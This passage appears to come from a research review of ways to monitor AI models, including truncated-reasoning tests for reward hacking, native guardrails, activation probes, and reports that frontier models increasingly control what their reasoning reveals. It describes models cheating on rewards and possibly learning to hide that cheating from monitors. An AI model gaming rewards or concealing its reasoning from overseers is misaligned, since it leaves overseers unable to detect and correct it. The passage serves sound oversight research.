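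Monitors can also use evidence from the watched model that does not appear in its text. Wang and colleagues propose cutting off a model's reasoning at several points and making it answer immediately. A model that already has the answer from a hint earns its reward early, while one that has to solve the problem usually needs most of its reasoning. In tests on a 3B model, this method identified cheating in maths with an F1 score close to 100, compared with about 70 for a 72B monitor. In programming, it scored about 60, while a 32B monitor scored below 10.

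This method does not need a strong monitor, but it requires access to the reward and to a version of the model from before it learned to cheat. It is also designed for tasks that require written reasoning. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising early answers during training would teach a model to hide its cheating from this method too.

Other methods read the internal activity of the model they monitor. *PGuard* (2026) distinguishes native guardrails, which use signals from the monitored model, from external ones, which run a separate safety model. A native guardrail can be very small because the large model it monitors has already interpreted the text, so the guardrail's size is a poor measure of the ability it draws on.

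The main difficulty is finding a signal that remains reliable on new cases. Khan and Khan also built a version of their companion that reads internal activity, and it detected when an agent was stuck or repeating itself with an AUROC of 0.84. But they trained it on only 35 examples, labelled by the model being monitored, and picked the best of four layers. In a later session they collected only three examples of an agent in trouble, too few to calculate a valid AUROC. Sadasivan's probe for wrong answers had also seemed to work on a similarly small scale, but it failed on new prompts.

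Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's production monitors build on tools that turn internal activity into readable text, but his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute finds that frontier models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning reveals. It concludes that no other method can yet fully replace reading that reasoning.
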